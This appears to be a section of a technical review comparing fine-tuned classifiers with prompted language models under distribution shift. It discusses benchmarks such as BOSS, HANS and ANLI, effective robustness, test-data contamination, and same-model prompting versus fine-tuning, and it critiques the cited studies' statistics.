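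Conventions that can be stated in a sentence matter, but they account for a small part of what labelled data can recover. Labelled examples may also convey unwritten conventions, though this experiment can't show that.

In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared existing fine-tuned classifiers with nine zero-shot language models on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages. Among the ten systems on each test set, GPT-5 ranked 2.3 on average, GPT-4o 2.4 and the fine-tuned classifier 3.2. Most of the language models equalled or beat the classifier on sentiment in parliamentary speeches, but the classifier beat most of them on topics and on genres of web text. Their explanation is similar to the one above: sentiment is a broad notion, whereas topic and genre labels follow specific guidelines.

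The topic results only weakly support this, because a language model labelled the training data for both topic classifiers. GPT-4o, prompted zero-shot, labelled the parliamentary data, so that classifier cannot have learned human annotators' unstated habits from its training labels. Humans labelled the genre training data, but each South Slavic genre test set has only 80 texts, and the annotation process had removed difficult ones. Each model also ran only once per test set.

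### What 500 labels add

If training data carry information that a label's name lacks, a small amount of it should narrow the gap. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this in 13 comparisons on 11 of their test sets, with 500 training labels and another 376 to 1,000 for validation. They measured the share of the gap that each method closed:

share closed = (method's score − Jev's zero-shot score) / (paper's score − Jev's zero-shot score)

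One method kept Jev's weights fixed and optimised the questions it was asked. Over four rounds, a language model examined Jev's errors and proposed new questions, and a logistic regression (a simple trained classifier) turned Jev's answers into a label. A second method fine-tuned an encoder, usually RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large. The third fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

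| Method | Median share of gap closed | Within 0.5 points of the paper's score, or above | Accuracy on INLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, zero-shot | 0% | 0 of 13 | 76.8% |
| Jev, optimised questions | 72% | 3 of 13 | 81.8% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 6 of 13 | 85.9% |
| Paper's method, full training data | 100% | 13 of 13 | 92.4% |

Excluding one dataset on which encoder training was unstable, optimised questions and encoders were equivalent within 2 points, so the 72% and 59% do not mean that optimised questions beat encoders. On INLI, the only NLI set in this experiment, the encoder was significantly better, and the paper's full training data added another 6.5 points.

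The 72% is also imprecise (95% interval 41% to 97%), and eight of the 13 comparisons were chosen because conventions seemed to cause a large gap. The five comparisons selected by a fixed rule had nearly the same medians as all 13, at 72%, 58% and 100%. Qwen was trained only once per comparison.

### Familiar labels, and cost

On well-known benchmarks with plain labels, the gap is much smaller. Valdes Gonzalez compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the best macro-F1 scores of each kind:

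| Dataset | Labels | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 2 | 94.84 | 96.48 | −1.64 |
| SST-2, sentiment of phrases | 2 | 94.42 | 94.41 | 0.01 |
| AG News, topics | 4 | 94.63 | 91.35 | 3.28 |
| DBPedia, kinds of entity | 14 | 99.40 | 98.83 | 0.57 |

The study reports no paired tests, but every gap except the one on SST-2 is more than three times its unpaired standard error. Claude was the best prompted model throughout. On SST-2 it scored 91.78 zero-shot and needed worked examples to match the fine-tuned classifier.

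Valdes Gonzalez argues that encoders are the better choice when cost and speed are taken into account. At January 2026 prices, a million requests cost $5 to $33 with an encoder and $192 to $2,702 with a prompted model. Depending on the dataset, the cheapest prompted option cost about 25 to 42 times as much as the most expensive encoder. These figures exclude labelling and training costs. The encoders' speed advantage is less consistent. On IMDB's long reviews, GPT-4o had a shorter median response time than two of the three encoders.

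Decision models have since weakened the cost argument. Jev's median cost in Šuppa and Kopčan's study is equivalent to $50 per million examples. Piccolo and colleagues paid about $20 per million to process short social-media texts.

### Emotions in ten datasets

Piccolo and colleagues had every system's answer to every example, so they could use paired tests throughout. The task was to label social-media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, in ten datasets and five languages. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on each dataset with three seeds and ran the prompted models with four versions of the question. They tested one encoder, from the company tabularisai, on all ten datasets, and the other, XLM-EMO, on eight, because it had already been trained on data from the remaining two.

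The tabularisai encoder led Jev by an average of 0.9 points of macro-F1 over the ten datasets, with a 90% interval from −0.7 to 4.0. The interval includes zero and extends beyond the 2-point equivalence margin, so the result is inconclusive.

The average also combines very large gaps in both directions. On BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts, the three best prompted models beat the encoders by 13 to 16 points. On GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit posts, the encoders won by 17 to 22 points. For a dataset outside the study, Piccolo and colleagues predict a gap of −20 to 22 points between the tabularisai encoder and Jev.

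GoEmotions may be another case of an unstated convention. Its "joy" label merges many finer positive emotions, and Jev labelled 475 of the 2,034 joy texts as anger or sadness, compared with 166 for the encoder. But GoEmotions also has by far the most training data (24,802 texts, against BRIGHTER's 1,388), which could also explain the gap. The study includes only one large dataset, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

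### From home data to other data

A classifier can score well on a paper's own test split by learning any pattern that holds in the paper's data. These patterns include the annotators' conventions, which a user may want the classifier to learn, and unwanted shortcuts like the negation words in SNLI. A high score doesn't show how much of the performance comes from each, or how much would carry over to other data. Likewise, Jev's 12 matches don't establish that it would keep up with those methods after a shift.

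Piccolo and colleagues measured what survives by testing each encoder on datasets it had not been fine-tuned on:

| Encoder | Gap to Jev, trained on the test dataset | Gap to Jev, trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| tabularisai (10 test sets) | 0.9 | −15.5 |
| XLM-EMO (8 test sets) | 1.1 | −8.3 |

Both columns use the same test texts and differ only in the encoder's training data. Jev's score therefore stays fixed, and the reversal cannot come from harder test examples, which are a common problem when measuring shift.

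The second column averages over every source of training data, including poor ones. Even when the best source for each test set was picked in hindsight, Jev stayed ahead by an average of 7.1 points against tabularisai and 4.8 against XLM-EMO. The XLM-EMO result may not hold on new datasets, where the predicted gap ranges from −29 to 13 points.

Moving to another emotion dataset changes both the texts and the rules for labelling them. When only the texts change, a trained classifier may keep most of its lead. EZ-STANCE, one of the test collections that Šuppa and Kopčan used, labels tweets by whether they support or oppose a target. The paper's method led Jev by 20.5 points on targets absent from the training data, and by 18.8 points on tweets from subject areas absent from the training data.

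Natural language inference (NLI) shows a similar contrast. The ESIM network trained on MultiNLI kept almost all its accuracy on new genres from the same collection effort but did much worse on SNLI, which was collected separately. These comparisons involve different tasks and models, and SNLI differs from MultiNLI in more than its labelling, so they only suggest that a classifier's lead depends on whether the new data follow the training data's labelling rules as well as on how unfamiliar the text is.

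## Benchmark comparisons across shifted datasets

Some larger studies train classifiers on one dataset per task, then test both the classifiers and prompted models on several other datasets. Using many datasets makes a result less likely to depend on one unusual test set. But the researchers have to choose which datasets count as shifted, and that choice can favour one kind of model.

### How BOSS chose its datasets

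*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BOSS. It covers five tasks, each with one dataset for training and in-distribution testing and three shifted test sets. The figures below are from the June 2023 preprint.

For NLI they started with eight candidate datasets and chose MultiNLI for training because it is large and varied. They wanted shifted sets whose text differed from MultiNLI's and on which a MultiNLI-trained classifier did badly. They measured similarity by comparing the datasets' premises with SimCSE, an encoder that turns texts into vectors, on a scale where 100 means identical. They measured difficulty by testing a T5 model (an encoder with an added text generator) fine-tuned on MultiNLI. This model scored 89.4% on MultiNLI itself.

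| Candidate | Labels | Similarity to MultiNLI | T5 accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 47 | 87.3% | Dropped, too similar |
| BioNLI, biomedical abstracts | 2 | 2 | 77.6% | Dropped, too easy |
| DocNLI, whole documents | 2 | 35 | 75.7% | Dropped, too easy |
| CB, news, fiction and speech | 3 | 68 | 63.4% | Dropped, too similar |
| WANLI | 3 | 85 | 63.3% | Kept |
| ContractNLI, legal contracts | 3 | 4 | 37.1% | Kept |
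| ANLI | 3 | 16 | 36.2% | Kept |

WANLI is the most similar of all, but they kept it because its authors had built it from MultiNLI, so some similarity was expected.

They kept the three sets on which the classifier scored lowest. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to be difficult, but it gives BOSS as a whole the same bias as ANLI. Both overstate how much performance a classifier loses on a typical new dataset, and both favour prompted models, which were not used in the selection.

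### Results on NLI

The prompted models in BOSS include LLaMA-7B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003. The examples in the few-shot rows come from MultiNLI. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 65.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, zero-shot | 68.8 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 49.0 |
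| gpt-3.5-turbo, few-shot | 68.1 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.5 |
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 69.7 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 52.2 |
| text-davinci-003, few-shot | 71.2 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 53.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, zero-shot | 32.8 | 26.8 | 68.2 | 44.4 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are better on in-distribution data and that prompted language models are preferable on shifted data. The results on ANLI fit this conclusion: the smaller T5 leads zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo by 20.6 points on MultiNLI but trails it by 10.7 on ANLI. On WANLI, however, the smaller T5 still leads by 14.4 points. Zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo is about as accurate there as always answering "neutral", which would score 48%. When it is given examples from WANLI's training data, its accuracy is still only 49.5%.

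The classifier leads on WANLI even though the dataset's pairs were selected for being hard for a MultiNLI-trained encoder. That selection might be expected to favour the prompted model. The classifier's lead may come from how closely WANLI follows MultiNLI's sentence patterns and labelling rules. This would fit the emotion and stance results, where trained classifiers kept more of their lead when the labelling rules stayed the same.

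On ANLI, the gap between fine-tuning and prompting depends on which fine-tuned classifier is compared. T5-3B, with about 3 billion weights, scores 0.9 points below zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo, and a smaller T5 scores 10.7 points below it. BOSS reports no significance tests for these comparisons, but the unpaired formula gives a standard error of about 1.25 points for the difference on ANLI's 3,200 test pairs. Sampling alone could therefore easily produce the 0.9-point gap, while the 10.7-point gap is almost nine standard errors. The smaller model's size is unclear, because the paper's main text describes it as T5-base and an appendix gives the same scores for T5-large.

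The ContractNLI scores are less reliable. The dataset's premises average about 1,700 words, compared with 20 in MultiNLI. T0-3B and T5-3B, two untuned models not in the table, both scored exactly 46.29%, as they would if they gave every pair the same label. LLaMA-7B has the highest ContractNLI score in the table, 68.2%, but does no better than guessing on MultiNLI, so that score probably doesn't reflect skill at inference.

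Across all five tasks, prompting has a smaller advantage under shift than the paper's conclusion suggests. Zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo beat the smaller fine-tuned models on eight of the 15 shifted sets, and text-davinci-003 beat them on nine. Each did better than the fine-tuned models on seven of the nine classification sets (NLI, sentiment and toxicity) and worse on all three named entity recognition sets.

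### General robustness methods

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether five general training methods could make the classifiers more robust:

- **EDA** adds copies of the training texts with words randomly replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted.
- **FreeLB** shifts the word vectors slightly during training, in the direction that most increases the loss.
- **Focal loss** gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence.
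- **Label smoothing** trains towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct label.
- **The ensemble method** trains the classifier together with another model that is meant to absorb the dataset's shortcuts.

| Training | MultiNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 89.40 | 36.19 | 37.06 | 63.32 |
| EDA | 65.57 | 34.50 | 46.25 | 46.40 |
| FreeLB | 89.83 | 36.13 | 40.94 | 63.58 |
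| Focal loss | 89.17 | 36.53 | 39.26 | 63.32 |
| Label smoothing | 89.68 | 36.50 | 39.36 | 62.86 |
| Ensemble | 77.67 | 35.16 | 17.79 | 17.79 |

No method gained more than 0.4 points on ANLI or WANLI. EDA gained 9 points on ContractNLI, but its score of 46.25% is one correct example below what a classifier would get by always predicting the same label, and it lost 24 points on MultiNLI. The ensemble's identical scores on two unrelated test sets suggest a copying error in the table. Across all tasks, only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets, and plain fine-tuning remained a strong baseline.

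Most of these methods do not target a particular weakness. Methods that target a known shortcut need a separate assessment, and the one ensemble in this table is not enough to judge them by.

### Strong classifiers often hold up

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) argue that some popular tests of distribution shift are no longer difficult. They collected the pairings of training and test data used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 of them. They then fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and averaged each model's results over three seeds.

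In 14 pairings, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted data. MultiNLI-trained models did well on MultiNLI's mismatched genres and on SNLI but not on DNLI, a set based on dialogue. The 3-point limit is an allowance for random variation and does not come from a formal test. It is large for a set like SNLI, where an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points. Only one of the 19 models has to meet the criterion, so meeting it shows that a robust classifier exists for a pairing but gives less evidence about how robust the typical classifier is.

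The results of BOSS and this study agree better than their conclusions suggest. The T5 classifier in BOSS lost only 2.1 points on SNLI, and Yuan and colleagues dropped SNLI from the benchmark. They did not consider the mismatched genres as a separate test set because they found them too similar to the matched ones. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has 13 shifted test datasets, including both of these easier NLI sets but not DNLI, as Gupta and colleagues point out. The average loss under shift therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

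Challenge sets are another matter. The best classifiers that scored at least 85% in-distribution reached these accuracies:

| Challenge set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6% |
| HANS, word overlap | 98.9% |
| HANS, two narrower rules | 70.3% and 71.2% |

The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but this must be a mistake. The three parts are the same size, so no model's overall score could exceed the average of the best scores on each part, which is 80%.

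The ANLI results average about 56% when weighted by round size, compared with 50.9% for the best prompted model in BOSS. The two studies used different set-ups, and the 56% comes from choosing the best of many models on the test data. Still, the comparison adds to the evidence that BOSS's ANLI result reflects the weakness of its smaller classifier as well as a difference between fine-tuning and prompting. Gupta and colleagues also ran Mistral-7B few-shot, and it scored below 70% on the in-distribution NLI data and failed most of the NLI challenge sets.

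Better training data also helped. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on WANLI scored only 78.3% in-distribution, but it lost little or no accuracy on any part of HANS. It also had a smaller gap between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on several other challenge sets than models trained on older NLI data.

Some apparent failures come from wrong labels. Automatic attacks edit a text until a classifier changes its answer, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel edited MultiNLI pairs and found that three of five attack methods had changed the correct label about 40% of the time. They estimate GPT-4's own error rate at 10–20%, so the exact share is uncertain but still too large to ignore. The labels in a benchmark built from such edits need human checks before its scores can be used to measure robustness.

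### Newer prompted models

The prompted models in BOSS are old, and their weak scores on MultiNLI are out of date. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, GPT-4o scored about the same on MultiNLI as the fine-tuned T5 models in BOSS. It would therefore start about level with them before any shift, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo started 20 points behind.

Newer models don't lead on every dataset. GPT-4o only matched a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on HANS, and Jev trailed the trained method on INLI. These results don't show how current models would do on ANLI or WANLI. ANLI scores from 2023 are no longer a good guide to current performance on ANLI, and neither are improvements on MultiNLI, since classifiers that score 90% on MultiNLI range from near chance to well above it on ANLI.

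### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a measure meant to adjust for differences in in-distribution accuracy when comparing models under shift. Taori and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in 2020, after researchers had noticed that a model's accuracy on one test set often closely predicts its accuracy on another.

To calculate it, a researcher first fits a trend to a set of baseline models, usually fine-tuned ones:

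predicted shifted accuracy = expit(w × logit(x) + b)

Here x is the in-distribution accuracy, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. The function logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together, and expit is its inverse. Effective robustness is the model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy the line predicts.

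Suppose w is 1 and b is −1. If a prompted model scores 80% in-distribution, logit(x) is 1.386 and its predicted accuracy on the shifted data is expit(0.386), or 59.5%. If it scores 70% on that data, its effective robustness is 10.5 points. A classifier that scores 90% in-distribution has a predicted accuracy of 76.8%. If it scores 77% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is only 0.2 points, although it is 7 points more accurate there than the prompted model.

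*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the measure to more than 350 models that answer questions about a passage. The in-distribution data was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the 15 shifted datasets included questions about Amazon reviews, film plots and medical articles. The performance metric was F1, which here measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one.

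Most fine-tuned models followed the same trend between SQuAD score and performance on the shifted datasets, whatever their architecture. Updating only a small part of the weights made no noticeable difference, nor did the robustness methods FreeLB and RXF. This agrees with the results in BOSS. Zero-shot and few-shot prompted models did much better on the shifted datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.

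The best fine-tuned models scored much higher on SQuAD than the few-shot models. The top one was more than 10 points ahead of the best few-shot model on SQuAD but about level with it on the shifted data, so a user would have had little reason to prefer either on accuracy for new kinds of questions. Awadalla and colleagues base their conclusions on trends over hundreds of models and give no significance test for the main comparison.

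NLI may not suit the method as well as question answering does. Yuan and colleagues varied the size and training of their classifiers and plotted MultiNLI accuracy against accuracy on each shifted set. As MultiNLI accuracy rose, shifted accuracy first fell and then rose. They suggest that classifiers of middling ability rely most on shortcuts such as word overlap, and that stronger ones overcome this reliance. A single straight line would misdescribe this V-shaped relationship. The method would also compare a prompted model that scores 69% on MultiNLI with small or half-trained classifiers, which nobody would deploy.

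### One reference set or several

Effective robustness depends on the test set chosen as the reference. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that using a single reference set is unfair when models have different training data.

When robustness is measured as the drop in accuracy from a reference dataset, the choice of reference can change which classifier seems more robust, even if both are equally accurate on the shifted data. Suppose one classifier is trained on news and another on reviews, and each scores 90% on its own kind of text, 80% on the other's and 75% on tweets. With news as the reference, the review classifier seems more robust because its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, while the news classifier's falls from 90% to 75%. With reviews as the reference, the ranking reverses.

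Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real image models. They compared models trained on ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. Each group generally looked more robust when the reference set came from the other group's training data. They propose predicting shifted accuracy from two reference sets, one for each source of training data:

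predicted shifted accuracy = expit(w₁ × logit(x₁) + w₂ × logit(x₂) + b)

One experiment tested 148 classifiers on CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the only reference set, models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points. Adding ImageNet as a second reference set reduced the average to 0.56 points. The advantage of zero-shot image models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned images, also shrank with several reference sets.

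The experiments cover only images, but the reasoning applies to text. SQuAD is in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on it but generally not for a zero-shot model. The zero-shot model's SQuAD score is therefore low relative to its ability. This lowers the out-of-distribution score predicted from it, which raises the model's effective robustness. Some of the advantage that Awadalla and colleagues measured could come from this effect.

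The remedy is harder to apply to large language models because it needs a labelled test set that represents each model's training data, and a large language model's training data is mostly unpublished and covers far more than one task. For choosing between two models, it is simpler to compare their accuracies on the shifted data directly. This comparison doesn't need a test set that represents the training data, so the objection doesn't affect it. For example, BOSS's result on WANLI holds regardless of which data counts as in-distribution for gpt-3.5-turbo.

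### Test data seen in pretraining

The gap on shifted data can also mislead because the prompted model may have seen the test examples in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues warn that this could inflate the language models' scores in BOSS and make memorisation look like generalisation. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two shifted datasets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests.

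The effect is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. If a model would get a share a of the examples right without any leak, and it has memorised the answers to a random share m, its score is

a + m × (1 − a)

If gpt-3.5-turbo were no better on ANLI than the smaller T5, which scored 36.2%, it would need to have memorised about 17% of the test answers to reach 46.8%. That is possible, but its results on MultiNLI don't suggest large-scale memorisation. BOSS used MultiNLI's matched validation set, which had been public for years, and the model got almost a third of it wrong. This argument doesn't work for a current model that scores above 90%.

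The direction of the error depends on which test set leaked into the language model's training data. If the shifted set leaked, prompting looks better under shift than it is. If only the original set leaked, the prompted model's accuracy on that set is too high, so its drop under shift looks too large, but the gap between the two models on the shifted set is unaffected.

Some models are known to have been trained on data from the benchmarks' training sets. Gupta and colleagues used Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, on ten datasets with small edits that change the correct answer. Its instruction training included the training data for all but one of the original tasks. Such a model has effectively been fine-tuned on the task, even if the experimenter only prompts it, though this is not the same as having been trained on the test answers.

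Indirect evidence also suggests that familiar text helps. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which reading comprehension fell by up to 70% on passages from pretraining data whose content had since changed. Memory of the original passages is a plausible explanation, but the later versions could also be harder to understand.

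Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways, each with a cost:

- **Newer test data.** Examples written after a model's training data ends cannot have been in it. Yuan and colleagues call this shift in time the only one that can be confirmed for large language models. The new labels must follow the old rules, or the comparison will also measure a change of convention.
- **Documented models.** If a developer publishes the training data, researchers can search it for the test pairs. Gupta and colleagues chose Mistral-7B partly because its release information indicated that its instruction data did not include the standard collections of language tasks. That does not rule out a leak in pretraining.
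- **Rewritten examples.** Changing the wording of old test pairs prevents an exact match with memorised text, but a model may still recognise the original.

### Shift in the prompts people send

Seegmiller and Preum studied shift over time directly, along with differences between groups of users and between places. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models and the models' answers, so it covers all kinds of requests, not only classification.

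Researchers fine-tuned three base models, Llama 3 8B and two from the Qwen2.5 family, on 27 selections of prompts and answers, which gave 81 models. For each of 192 settings, they compared a model trained on one selection with an "oracle" trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. Both had the same base model and amount of training data. GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer to each of 100 prompts.

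| Shift | Similarity of prompts | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity measure, called MAUVE, is near 0 for very different collections of text and averaged 0.96 for random samples from WildChat.

The paper's abstract reports a "73% average loss". This is the average of the three loss rates, so it means that the shifted model lost 73% of the comparisons, not that its quality or accuracy fell by 73%. If a judge always prefers the slightly better answer, a small difference in quality would produce a high loss rate.

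Models trained on older data had a modest disadvantage against the oracle, which was trained on data from all months up to the test month. They won about 45% of the comparisons that had a winner. The disadvantage grew with the delay between training and testing. A Qwen model trained on months 0 to 3 won 30% of its comparisons on month 7 and lost 53%. The two models' training data overlapped in time, which probably made the models more alike.

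The other two results are harder to interpret. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different months, yet the loss rate for user groups was twice as high, so dissimilarity between prompts cannot fully explain the losses. A useful control would compare two models trained on separate random samples from the same source, which should win about equally often. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples as a baseline for their similarity measures, but their main results include neither such a baseline for the loss rates nor significance tests.

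LENS suggests that a model fine-tuned on one population's requests can serve a second population worse than a model fine-tuned on the second population's own requests. It compared only fine-tuned models, so it provides no evidence on whether a prompted model with unchanged weights would have performed better.

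## The same language model prompted and fine-tuned

In most of the comparisons so far, the fine-tuned classifier and the prompted model were different networks. The prompted model was usually much larger and had learned from far more text. If it holds up better under shift, the reason could be that its weights were left unchanged or that it was a better model to begin with. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to an earlier study that compared GPT-3 (175 billion weights) with RoBERTa-large (about 350 million).

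The remedy is to prompt a pretrained model and fine-tune a copy of it. The two versions share their size, architecture and pretraining, so any difference between them must come from how the researcher adapted them to the task. The adaptations can differ in more than whether the weights changed. For instance, the two versions may have had different numbers of labelled examples, or only one of them may write out its reasoning before it answers.

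### Sixteen examples

Mosbach and colleagues used seven sizes of OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same text. Each model got 16 labelled examples, either in its prompt or as training data for 40 passes of fine-tuning. The examples came from MultiNLI without its neutral pairs, or from RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset with two labels. They tested the models under distribution shift on the word-overlap part of HANS, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They repeated this for each model with ten random draws of 16 examples.

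Both versions answered "Yes" or "No" through the model's ordinary output layer, so fine-tuning didn't have to train a new classification layer from scratch. These are the gaps on HANS, fine-tuned minus prompted, in percentage points. The columns differ in the training data and in how the researchers chose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from some point in training:

| OPT size | RTE, chosen on RTE | RTE, chosen on HANS | MultiNLI, chosen on MultiNLI | MultiNLI, chosen on HANS |
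|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

For the two smallest models, every gap was within 2 points of zero.

With checkpoints chosen on RTE, the fine-tuned model scored 11 points higher on HANS than the prompted one at 13 billion weights, and about the same at 30 billion. Part of the gap at 13 billion comes from the prompted model's poor performance. The published differences imply that it scored about 53%, barely above guessing, and that the fine-tuned model scored about 64%. The prompted 30-billion model scored 60.5%.

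Comparing prompting and fine-tuning on models of different sizes can be misleading. In the same experiment, fine-tuning was ahead or about level at every size, but the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points on HANS. A researcher who had tested only those two would have concluded that prompting is more robust.

### The t-tests and the choice of checkpoint

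Mosbach and colleagues tested these differences with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of runs vary equally:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average accuracies, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. Because the runs used different sets of 16 examples, the test compares the two methods, not just one particular classifier and prompt. With ten runs per method, t must exceed roughly 2.1 to 2.3 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

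The paper compares every fine-tuned model size with every prompted size, in a 7 × 7 grid of 49 tests. Only the seven tests on the diagonal use the same model for both methods. OPT has eight such grids, one for each combination of two training datasets, two test distributions and two ways of choosing a checkpoint. That makes 392 tests, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple testing. If no real differences existed, about 20 of the tests would be significant by chance.

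An 11-point lead tested on its own is significant if its standard error is below about 5 points. With a Bonferroni correction over one grid, the standard error would have to be below about 2.8 points. Correcting over only the seven same-size tests would be less strict and would fit the paper's main question better.

The choice of checkpoint matters more than the correction. A fine-tuning run produces many checkpoints, and Mosbach and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS fluctuates heavily during some runs. Picking the checkpoint with the best HANS accuracy uses the labels of the shifted test set. The prompted model had no such advantage, because it has no checkpoints and its prompt wording stayed fixed in these tests. At 30 billion weights, the choice of checkpoint alone changed the gap by 8 points with RTE and by 10 with MultiNLI.

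A practitioner might have a few labelled examples of the new kind of text. In one experiment with the 13-billion-parameter model, 50 HANS examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. But a fair comparison would then let the prompted model use the same 50, either to choose between prompts or to serve as worked examples.

According to the paper's conclusion, fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter model beat prompting it both in-distribution and under shift. The paper's tables don't support this for checkpoints chosen by in-distribution accuracy. With those checkpoints, fine-tuning was 1 point ahead of prompting on RTE and 6 points behind on MultiNLI, and it had no lead on HANS. The abstract's more modest claim, that the two methods generalise similarly, fits the results better. In a repeat on RTE with five sizes of Pythia, another model family, fine-tuning scored 0 to 8 points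 higher on HANS than prompting at the same model size.

### Ten thousand examples

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, made the comparison with newer models and over 600 times as many training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R on 10,000 SNLI pairs through the companies' fine-tuning services, each five times with different seeds. They gave the prompted versions three worked examples.

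They tested the models on 11 shifted sets in two groups. The harder group consists of the three rounds of ANLI, WANLI, the implied entailments from INLI, and COPA-NLI, a new set about which of two causes or effects is more likely. The easier group consists of MultiNLI's matched and mismatched sets, the rest of INLI, SciTail (science statements) and FEVER-NLI (factual claims). These are average accuracies in percent:

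| Model | SNLI | Harder sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Command R, fine-tuned | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of SNLI | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

Fine-tuning raised both models' accuracy on SNLI and lowered it on the harder sets, so the trade-off between fine-tuning and prompting also appears within a single model. On the easier sets, fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy and raised Gemini's.

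The amount of training data made little difference within the range tested. GPT-4o-mini scored between 59.6% and 59.7% on the harder sets whether it was trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 pairs. On the easier sets its score fell from 81.0% to 79.2% as the training data grew, while its SNLI accuracy rose by 0.6 points.

The two versions also differed in how they answered, because the worked examples in the prompts included written-out reasoning, while the fine-tuned models learned to give only the label. Some of the loss may therefore come from skipping the reasoning rather than from changing the weights. Separating the two effects would require testing the model either prompted without reasoning or fine-tuned to reason before it answers.

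### How much of the gap comes from the model

These results allow a rough division of the gap between an ordinary fine-tuned encoder and a prompted language model. Going from fine-tuned DeBERTa-large to fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini changes the model. Going from there to prompted GPT-4o-mini changes only the adaptation. In percentage points:

| Prompted model's lead over DeBERTa-large | Total | From the model | From the adaptation |
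|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, harder sets | 16.33 | 11.20 | 5.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, harder sets | 28.43 | 17.48 | 10.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini, easier sets | 3.51 | 0.11 | 3.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, easier sets | −0.37 | 1.86 | −2.23 |

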